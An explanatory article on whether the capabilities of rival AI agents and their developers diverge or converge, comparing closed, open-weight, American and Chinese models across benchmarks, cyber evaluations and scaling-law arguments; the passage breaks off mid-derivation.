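# Whether the capabilities of rival AI agents will diverge or converge

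## What divergence and convergence of capabilities mean

Rival AI agents are AI systems that compete with one another in pursuing their goals. Examples include two trading programs that bid against each other on behalf of different firms, and two research assistants that compete for the same computer time. Their capabilities diverge if the gap between them grows and converge if it shrinks. Nobody knows which to expect as AI advances. Large computing budgets and private data can help a leader extend its lead, while copying and published research can help followers catch up.

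Whether capabilities diverge or converge matters because rivals often divide things according to strength. If one agent could take two thirds of a market in an open fight, both may prefer to settle on roughly that division without fighting. If the weaker agent later catches up, it has reason to ask for half, and the two must then renegotiate the division or fight.

### What an agent's capability consists of

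An agent's capability is what it can get done. Much of it comes from the model, a trained neural network stored as a long list of numbers called weights. Developers use computation to build the model (training compute), and users need more each time they run it (inference compute). With more inference compute, an agent can reason for longer or attempt a problem several times. Capability also depends on tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, and on the scaffold, the surrounding software that passes tasks to the model and carries out its instructions. Private information, such as a client's records or notes from the agent's earlier work, adds to capability too.

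Published scores tend to combine these. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, runs most models inside its own scaffold, so the results reflect both the model and the scaffold. Inference spending also varies widely, even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, at list prices, the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

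Agents that run on copies of one model have the same weights, so their capabilities can differ only if they have different inference compute, tools or information. Such a gap can open or close as soon as somebody changes a budget or grants access to a database. When the developer ships a better version to every customer, all the copies improve together. Agents on rival models also differ in their weights. A bigger inference budget may make up for part of that difference, but otherwise the weaker agent has to wait for a better model, which may take its developer months.

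### Gap, ratio, lag and catch-up time

The frontier is the highest capability that any system has reached at a given date. The leader is the developer or agent at the frontier, and a follower is one behind it. There are at least four ways to state how far behind:

- The capability gap is the difference between the two on a stated scale at one date.
- The ratio is the leader's score divided by the follower's.
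- The calendar lag is the time since the leader stood where the follower stands now.
- The catch-up time is the time the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped.

These can disagree, as an example with time horizons shows. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Suppose that horizons double every four months, the rate that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's original chart, and that the follower stays four months behind.

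| Months elapsed | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Gap | Ratio | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 2 | 4 months |
| 4 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours | 2 | 4 months |
| 8 | 32 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours | 2 | 4 months |
| 12 | 64 hours | 32 hours | 32 hours | 2 | 4 months |

In hours the pair has diverged eightfold within a year. By ratio and by lag, nothing has happened.

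The ratio and the lag agree here only because the pace of progress is steady. If horizons began doubling every two months and the follower stayed four months behind, the leader would be two doublings ahead instead of one, and the ratio would rise from 2 to 4. If progress slowed to a doubling every eight months and the ratio stayed at 2, the lag would grow to eight months. The steady pace is an assumption. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated a doubling time of seven months since 2019, which may have shortened to four months in 2024.

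Catch-up time depends on how fast the follower advances without a leader to learn from, which the table leaves out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that might agree to pause AI development. The follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to reach a leader that has halted, because most of its early progress comes from diffusion, the passage of knowledge from leader to follower, which fades as the gap closes. If the same follower has the leader's computing resources, it catches up in 4.4 months, though it still starts six months behind. The same lag is therefore compatible with very different catch-up times. Gan takes the six- and 12-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they should not be read as estimates for real countries.

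Gaps and ratios also depend on the scale used. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes were units of ability, this one version change would be a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. The essay suggests that the time humans need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so a constant ratio of horizons could reflect a constant difference in ability. On that reading, the difference in ability between the rivals in the table has stayed the same all year.

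Calendar lag and catch-up time avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the systems and the dates on which they reached each level, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change them. Lag still requires a rule for when two systems count as level, and careful analysts can choose different rules and get different lags from the same data. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download) were four months behind the frontier when it counted a model as level with any older one that was not significantly better. The lag was six months when it required the best estimate of the open model's capability to be higher.

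### Three instruments

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), by Epoch AI's count, into one number per model. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI then finds the values that best fit all the known results. Only the difference between C and D affects the score, so the zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, but calling GPT-5 "15% more capable" would be meaningless. Differences in points are more useful, at least if one accepts the S-shaped curve. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling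 of the time horizon. At that rate, the rivals in every row of the table would have been about five points apart.

ECI scores can hide differences in capability. A specialised model may score low and still be excellent in its own field, and developers can tune models to the tests. The scores also barely reflect inference compute, since Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 at 158.22 whether it reasons at length before answering or not at all. ECI omits models that a company keeps to itself, and these may matter most to a rival. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic showed METR test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen.

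Time horizons have a more natural unit, the time a task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases them on over a hundred software tasks that human experts have done or could do, and fits a curve that predicts how often a model succeeds on tasks of each length. A model with an eight-hour horizon is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that would take an expert eight hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

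The error bars are wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that they ran from 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a range that would cover both rivals' estimates in the table above for most of the year. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limits, still advises against reading anything into a lead of 10% or 20%. The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. For recent models, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

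Horizons also vary widely with the kind of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software work. Critics doubt that METR's trend holds even for ordinary research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the trend with OpenAI's internal data and finds that horizons on real work at OpenAI, measured at 80% success, grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would imply.

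Elo ratings, which come from chess, measure rivals by who beats whom. If A and B are the two players' ratings, the chance that A defeats B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. Of the three instruments, Elo comes closest to measuring what matters to agents in direct competition. But a rating applies only to the contest it comes from. Poker involves more luck than chess, so the same difference in skill produces a smaller rating gap in poker. And if two agents play only each other and improve at the same rate, their ratings don't change, even if both have become much better at everything else.

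All three instruments place agents on a single scale, but an agent's abilities vary from task to task. In OpenAI's data, agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's newest tests, which include designing a new evaluation for AI. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America, though the same models keep improving quickly at work that a computer can check.

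Two rivals can therefore each be ahead. Webster's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* proposes treating capability as a set of pairs, each consisting of a user and a task that the user can do with a given system. Some users can do things with an American model that no Chinese model allows. Others need to run a strong model on their own machines without the developer's permission, and for them an open Chinese model may be the one that works. If two agents specialise in this way, their capabilities diverge without either falling behind, and a single score won't show the divergence.

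### Capability and power

An agent's power to get its way against a rival depends on its resources and position as well as its capability. Two agents might run on identical weights, one with enough chips for a thousand copies and the other with enough for ten. Each copy is equally capable, but the first agent can search a hundred times as many options in the same hour. Position includes already controlling the data centre, holding the passwords and having a signature that a bank will accept. An agent with these advantages can beat a more capable rival.

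Resources can shift the balance of power even when capabilities don't change. In Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI during a pause, so the capability gap stays the same, but their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that secretly broke the agreement at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. It would need 8.6 months if it broke the agreement after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The step from capability to power is the part of such models with the least evidence behind it. Gan assumes that each country gets half of the strategic control if the two end up racing, even though one is six months ahead, and he describes this value as illustrative.

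Almost all the evidence on divergence and convergence concerns AI models and the companies and countries that build them. Applying it to agents that act for themselves requires assuming that an agent can use its model's abilities for its own goals, and that it can improve in some of the same ways a company can. A developer that falls behind can buy chips, hire people and train a new model. An agent would need money or permission to do the same, or would have to steal what it lacked. Otherwise its model stays the same until someone upgrades it, and the gap between the agent and its rivals changes suddenly, when other people decide to upgrade a model.

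One also has to assume that scores on tasks done alone predict success against an opponent. METR acknowledged in its original paper that none of its tasks involves interacting with other autonomous agents, and that competing with them would probably make the tasks harder (quoted in Witkin, *Against the METR graph*).

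## The gaps measured so far

Researchers have mostly compared leading AI companies with one another, closed models with open-weight ones, and American models with Chinese ones. The last two comparisons overlap. Since Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, nearly every new leading open-weight model has come from a Chinese company, so the lag of open models is a fair guide to China's lag.

### Leading companies

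The leading American companies are close together in capability. In the ECI scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has 159.4 points, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The spread of about four points is small compared with the uncertainty in any one score. The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 155.8 to 167.5.

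Release dates show similar gaps. Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026 with a score that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reached on 5 February. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, eight weeks after Google reached the same level. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average. Two months is therefore roughly one release cycle, and a company that looks two months behind can be in the lead a week later.

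### Closed and open-weight models

In October 2025, Epoch AI plotted the ECI scores of the best closed model and the best open-weight model at each date. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the calendar lag, and the vertical distance is the capability gap. Because the scores are noisy, Epoch AI treated statistically insignificant differences as ties, so the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, counts as having caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months.

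Open models lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch AI's headline gives the lag as about three months. The average gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. At times there was no gap. Llama 3.1-405B, an open model, rated level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

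For its May 2026 update, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To test significance, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark results at random and refitted the index to each sample. If the open model beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

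The increase from three months to four does not show divergence, because the October figure was 3.5 before rounding, the two methods differ, and the first average covers nearly three years while the second covers five months.

The two figures from May, a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months, also look inconsistent with each other. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year, so four months should be worth about 5 points. Most of the mismatch comes from the rule for ties. The 8-point gap is the difference between two best estimates, whereas the four-month lag counts ties in the open model's favor. Epoch AI's stricter rule compares only the best estimates and gives a lag of six months, which is worth 7 to 7.5 points.

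The stricter rule has a weakness too, because the frontier advances in jumps and a small difference in score can therefore change the measured lag a lot. GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in April 2026, scored 149.94, while GPT-5 had scored 150.00 eight months earlier. On best estimates, GLM-5.1 was still behind GPT-5 and so at least eight months behind the frontier. If it had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5, and its lag would have shrunk to the time since the next better model came out.

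The gap also moves a lot around these averages, so comparing two dates can suggest either divergence or convergence. Subtracting the scores in Epoch AI's table gives a gap of about 6 points in late January 2026, just after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5. The gap reached 9.5 points in March, after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, and was back near 6 for three days in late April, between the releases of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5.

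Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic work) and use different benchmarks for each, because developers work on each benchmark until it no longer separates good models from better ones. For each era, they set the best result to 100, average the scores, and measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model.

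In the reasoning era, that model was OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. An updated version of DeepSeek's R1 matched it 8.5 months later, in May 2025. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era, which somewhat overstates the drop between these two, since 4.8 and six months are 56% and 71% of 8.5.

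The study measures how long followers take to reproduce a known advance, not how long they take to catch up with the leaders, who keep releasing new models. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Followers can also learn from the leader's newer models while they work to reproduce the earlier advance.

The choice of benchmarks can reverse the result. On the tests of the early scaling era, DeepSeek V3 closed the gap in December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) instead uses the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. It matches each open model that beat all earlier open ones with the first closed model that scored at least as high. On this index, DeepSeek V3 only equalled Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months older, the widest lag in the series.

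The two results are compatible because the older tests were easy enough for both models to score near the top. The index uses today's hard benchmarks, on which the newest closed models of 2024 had already taken a clear lead. By June 2026 the lag on the index had fallen to 2 to 3.5 months.

### Public and private benchmarks

Open models do noticeably worse on private benchmarks, where testers keep the questions secret, than on public ones, where anyone can read them, including the people who train models.

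In a comparison across 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. The comparison measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same, for about 110 such crossings. The scores were usually 5 percentage points apart. For example, o1-preview passed several of them when it came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

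Few benchmarks have tested every important model, so the first model recorded as passing a threshold may not have been the first that could. Claude Opus 4.7 judged most of these cases, under human supervision. Benchmarks also tend to test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of an early lucky score and makes open models' lag look longer.

The difference between results on public and private tests has two main explanations. One is that developers of open models tune them harder to public benchmarks, or fail to remove the questions from their training data. The other is that the models are sometimes hosted badly. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through third-party services instead of the developer's own. These services can run a model slightly wrong, which would lower its score on private tests regardless of its ability.

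For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so that an outside host could not affect the results. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. It also built a private test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language.

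| Benchmark | Access | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (cyber) | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on the private one. Faulty hosting can't explain why the gap is larger on the private test, but tuning might. Tuning might also explain why Z.ai places GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

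Still, the case for tuning is weaker than it looks from the 36 points alone. Percentages bunch together near the top of a scale, so odds, the ratio of successes to failures, give a fairer comparison. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times those of GLM-5.2 on SWE-Bench Verified and 5 times on PortBench, which is consistent with tuning. But Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on both. If tuning to the public test were all that mattered, GLM-5.2 should have lost ground to both American models. GPT-5.5 may just be very good at translating programs.

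The difficulty of a benchmark also affects the measured gap. GLM-5.2 scores only about half as much as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, even though that benchmark is public. On the public tests where GLM-5.2 looks level, such as GPQA Diamond, every strong model already scores above 90%. Private benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so some of the extra lag on them may come from difficulty rather than secrecy.

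Some of the private benchmarks are not fully private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, is run through the servers of the companies whose models are being tested. Both leaks favour closed models, so they could make open models' lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is. Tuning to public tests probably explains a good part of the difference between the lags on public and private benchmarks, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from other causes.

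Performance on real work matters more for rivals, and real work resembles private benchmarks at least in that nobody has seen the questions in advance. Cloutier and colleagues report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but that SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this preference partly to better software around Fable and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

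### Cyber tasks

Hacking is one of the few fields with several independent estimates of the gap, and it is directly relevant to agents that might attack each other. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on narrow tasks, which check single skills such as finding a flaw in a program, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help.

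*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The main cyber range was a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On it, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

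AISI estimates from these results that the lag is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It regards the cyber ranges as weaker evidence, because it has few of them and can't always tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lack of planning. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so its estimate of the lag may be slightly too long.

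Every model on the range had the same limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, but the price of using them all varied widely. A full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. One run with Opus therefore cost as much as about 70 with the DeepSeek model. AISI didn't design its comparison to test whether 70 weaker attempts beat one stronger attempt, and the answer depends on the task.

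Lyptus Research, a safety research group, estimated from 291 cyber tasks that open models lag the leader by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The group measured time horizons, which it estimates have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the leader can handle tasks about twice as long. Extra inference compute can make a larger difference than that, since GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers gave it ten million tokens instead of two million. A follower given more tokens than the leader might therefore outdo it, if open models gain as much from extra tokens as GPT-5.3-Codex did.

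The most recent estimate, from October 2026, uses Cyber ECI, a version of the index for cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored where the closed frontier had stood 6 to 7 months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the June 2026 version of Cyber ECI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack.

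The October figure looks worse for open models than AISI's 4 to 7 months, but the tests differ, and the best models had improved in between. AISI paired each open model with the closed model it equalled, so its figure leaves out the gap from those closed models to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two models brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result does not indicate whether open models will reproduce those jumps.

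Open models show a similar gap outside cyber. In September 2026, Epoch AI found them about seven months behind at interpreting photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

### American and Chinese models

CAISI compares American and Chinese models using a method similar to the ECI's, but on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, as in Elo ratings. It then looks for when American models were at the level of a given Chinese model.

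When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind leading American models. CAISI used nine benchmarks in cyber, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, two of which had questions the developers couldn't have seen. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so it was about six months behind. The change from eight months to six may not be real progress, because the benchmarks CAISI lists for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning.

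For these two models there are several independent estimates, and they show how far the answer depends on the test.

| Measure | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 months | 4 months |
| Cyber ranges (AISI) | More than 7 months | Almost 7 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | About 8 months | About 6 months |

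The estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by a factor of almost four. They also differ on which of the two models was closer to the frontier when it was released.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, set off the same argument in public. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and other user interfaces, in tests by Arena, a company that evaluates AI models. In Arena's wider ranking for text, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Sol seven days before Kimi K3 came out, and that Anthropic had launched Fable 5 37 days before. Taken at face value, these results put Kimi K3 only weeks behind the American models.

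On ExploitBench, a harder test that CAISI and AISI ran jointly, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. One benchmark is thin evidence, and CAISI gives K3's cyber score an unusually wide interval because it rests on only 41 tasks, all of them about developing exploits. But a model that had caught up in every area shouldn't trail by a wide margin at anything important.

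Comparisons of released models probably understate how far the Chinese companies lag. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have much better models in-house, since they spend months testing before a release, while Z.ai and Moonshot use that time to keep improving their scores. Cloutier and colleagues accept that such delays exist but doubt that they explain the shrinking lag, because the delays are not new. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it.

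### A forecast of zero lag

A chart circulating in June 2026 projected that the open models' lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) made the projection by fitting a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis index, which had been falling since the summer of 2024. Dborin accompanied the forecast with jokes about the end of civilisation.

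Dborin then challenged the forecast himself. When he repeated the exercise on all 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis publishes, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. The fall had come largely from coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately. A developer of open models who concentrated on coding could produce this pattern without narrowing the overall gap.

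A straight line is a poor model of a lag even when the measure is good. It assumes that going from two months behind to one is as easy as going from ten to nine, but a follower that learns from the leader has less left to learn as it gets closer. Extended past December, the line would also show open models leading by more each month, which nobody was predicting. This line also starts near the widest lag on record. When a series drops from an unusual peak and then levels off, a straight line fitted to data that includes the drop will appear to head for zero.

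The forecast did not hold up. In late November 2026, days before the forecast date, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model and also the best Chinese model, scored 47.

The 18-point gap isn't comparable with the 9-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in June, because Artificial Analysis changed its method in the weeks before the 18-point gap was measured. Chinese models did badly on some of the added tests, such as one of how often a model makes things up. The two scores behind the 18-point gap also can't be converted into a lag in months without the date on which a closed model first reached 47 on the new version of the index.

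Tom's Hardware also writes that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, from the three to six months that Mozilla estimated for open-weight models in September, because of tighter American controls on chips and new defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The article gives no source or method for the nine-month estimate, so it is better read as a journalist's guess than as a measurement. In support, the article cites a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" from Epoch AI, which appears to be the October result for cyber tasks alone. However, private benchmarks had already shown a gap of 8 to 10 months, and DeepSeek V3 lagged by more than nine months in 2024.

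### Which way the lag is moving

The measures differ on the trend as well as the size of the gap. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag fell from almost ten months at the end of 2024 to about three in mid-2026. In the comparison of public and private benchmarks, it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has since grown on both kinds of test. Dborin's average over 18 benchmarks hardly changed. AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks narrowed up to the summer of 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, cites outside data that put the general lag at four to eight months after two years of narrowing. Most later estimates are within or near that range.

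Followers have stayed within months of the frontier for about two years, neither catching up for good nor falling steadily further behind. Estimates of a single model's lag can differ by six months, so a change of one or two months between studies is weak evidence of convergence or divergence.

A lag of months is a large difference in ability while progress is this fast. In the earlier table, horizons double every four months, and the best open model is four to eight months behind the best closed one. An agent on the closed model could therefore complete tasks two to four times as long as a rival on the open model could, even with the same budget and tools.

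## Compute and what it buys

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with a small fraction of American computing power. This is partly because extra training compute brings smaller and smaller improvements in a model's predictions, and reaching any given level of ability takes less compute every year. But developers with less compute may still fall behind, because a small improvement in prediction can make a large difference to what an agent can do.

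### The scaling law

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, over and over. Its loss measures how badly it predicts: the less probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this scaling law, a formula that researchers fitted to the results of many training runs:

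L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The formula assumes the developer divides them in the best way between a bigger model and more text. The 1.7 is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can get a model below, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other term, the reducible loss, falls as a power of compute, and halving it takes about 90 times as much compute.

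Suppose that a rich developer always has 16 times the compute of a poor one. As both scale up, the formula gives these losses:

| Poor developer's compute | Poor developer's loss | Rich developer's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations | 2.116 | 1.971 | 0.145 |
| 10^24 operations | 1.904 | 1.833 | 0.071 |
| 10^26 operations | 1.800 | 1.765 | 0.035 |

The ratio of the two developers' compute stays constant, but the gap between their models' losses halves each time both developers' compute grows a hundredfold. Both losses are approaching the same minimum, and the rich developer's is already closer to it.

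Gundlach and colleagues argue that the gap eventually shrinks even if the ratio keeps growing. In their model, a developer with a "meek" budget never spends more than $1,000 on training. Each year, hardware gives it 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Its effective compute, which counts both improvements, therefore grows about fourfold a year. The frontier developer benefits from the same two trends and also spends 3.6 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. The number of years until the loss gap peaks is

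t = ln( ln(g_h g_a g_i) / ln(g_h g_a) ) / (α ln g_i)

where g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment, and α is the exponent, 0.155. With these values the peak comes after about 3.3 years. After ten years the frontier developer has some 340,000 times the effective compute, and the gap is less than half its peak size. An older scaling law, with an exponent of 0.057, puts the peak at about ten years, so the timing is much less certain than the direction.

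Someone who only wants to run a model catches up sooner than someone who wants to train one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year. A user whose costs fall tenfold can run a model ten times as large for the same money, and a model that size normally takes about 100 times the compute to train. An agent that pays by the token from a fixed budget can therefore run a better model every year, until it can afford the best one on sale.

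The data only partly support the argument. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best one rapidly narrowed its gap with the best model at any price on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap stayed constant or grew, a result they call inconclusive. The result for cheap models isn't clear evidence for the scaling law either, since developers may have trained some of them on the outputs of expensive models.

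They also name cases where their argument may fail. The law describes how well a model imitates a fixed body of human text, but developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from what works. A small difference in average loss can also correspond to a large difference in skill. Very few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that can't add has only slightly higher loss. And in a contest, a stronger player can look for situations that its opponent handles badly.

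### Measures that converge and measures that don't

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, take up this problem, with all three authors of the earlier paper among them. They ask which measures of performance behave as loss does. Let the follower's effective compute grow by a factor a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b, both starting from C₀. If P(C) is the performance that compute C buys, a metric is "meek" when, for any such a and b,

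P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0 as t grows.

Otherwise it is "mighty", and the leader keeps an advantage for ever. They prove two results about which metrics are which:

- A metric with a ceiling is always meek, because both developers end up near the ceiling.
- A metric without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, provided that its growth is reasonably regular.

The double logarithm arises because both developers' compute grows exponentially. After many years, the logarithms of their compute are roughly t log b and t log a. The difference between these keeps growing, but their ratio approaches log b / log a, and taking a second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. The gap in a metric that grows like log log C therefore approaches a fixed size. The gap widens by the same amount each year if the metric grows like log C, and exponentially if it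 grows like a power of C.

Almost no useful measure grows as slowly as log log C, which rises only from 3.83 to 4.09 when compute (C) increases a millionfold, from 10^20 to 10^26 operations. In practice, then, the leader will keep an advantage indefinitely on any measure that has no ceiling and keeps responding to compute.

One pair of examples comes from the same data. The success rate on one-hour tasks has a ceiling of 100%, so it is meek. The time horizon has none, and it is mighty. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with a frontier model and a fixed-budget model that start level at GPT-4 in March 2023. Horizons at the frontier double every seven months, and the fixed-budget model follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Arithmetic with the constants they publish gives:

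| Years elapsed | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Frontier success on a one-hour task | Fixed-budget success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | Almost 100% | 97% |

The gap in success rates grows from 22 points to 27 and then falls below 3. Over the same years, the frontier model's horizon goes from three times the other's to more than 200 times. Fogelson and colleagues stress that these are stylised estimates, not forecasts. The table also shows that success rates that converge in the long run can diverge for years first.

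The two measures come apart because long tasks punish small errors. Suppose a task has n steps, each of which goes wrong with probability ε, and the agent must get them all right. The longest task that it finishes with probability q is then about

n ≈ −ln(q) / ε

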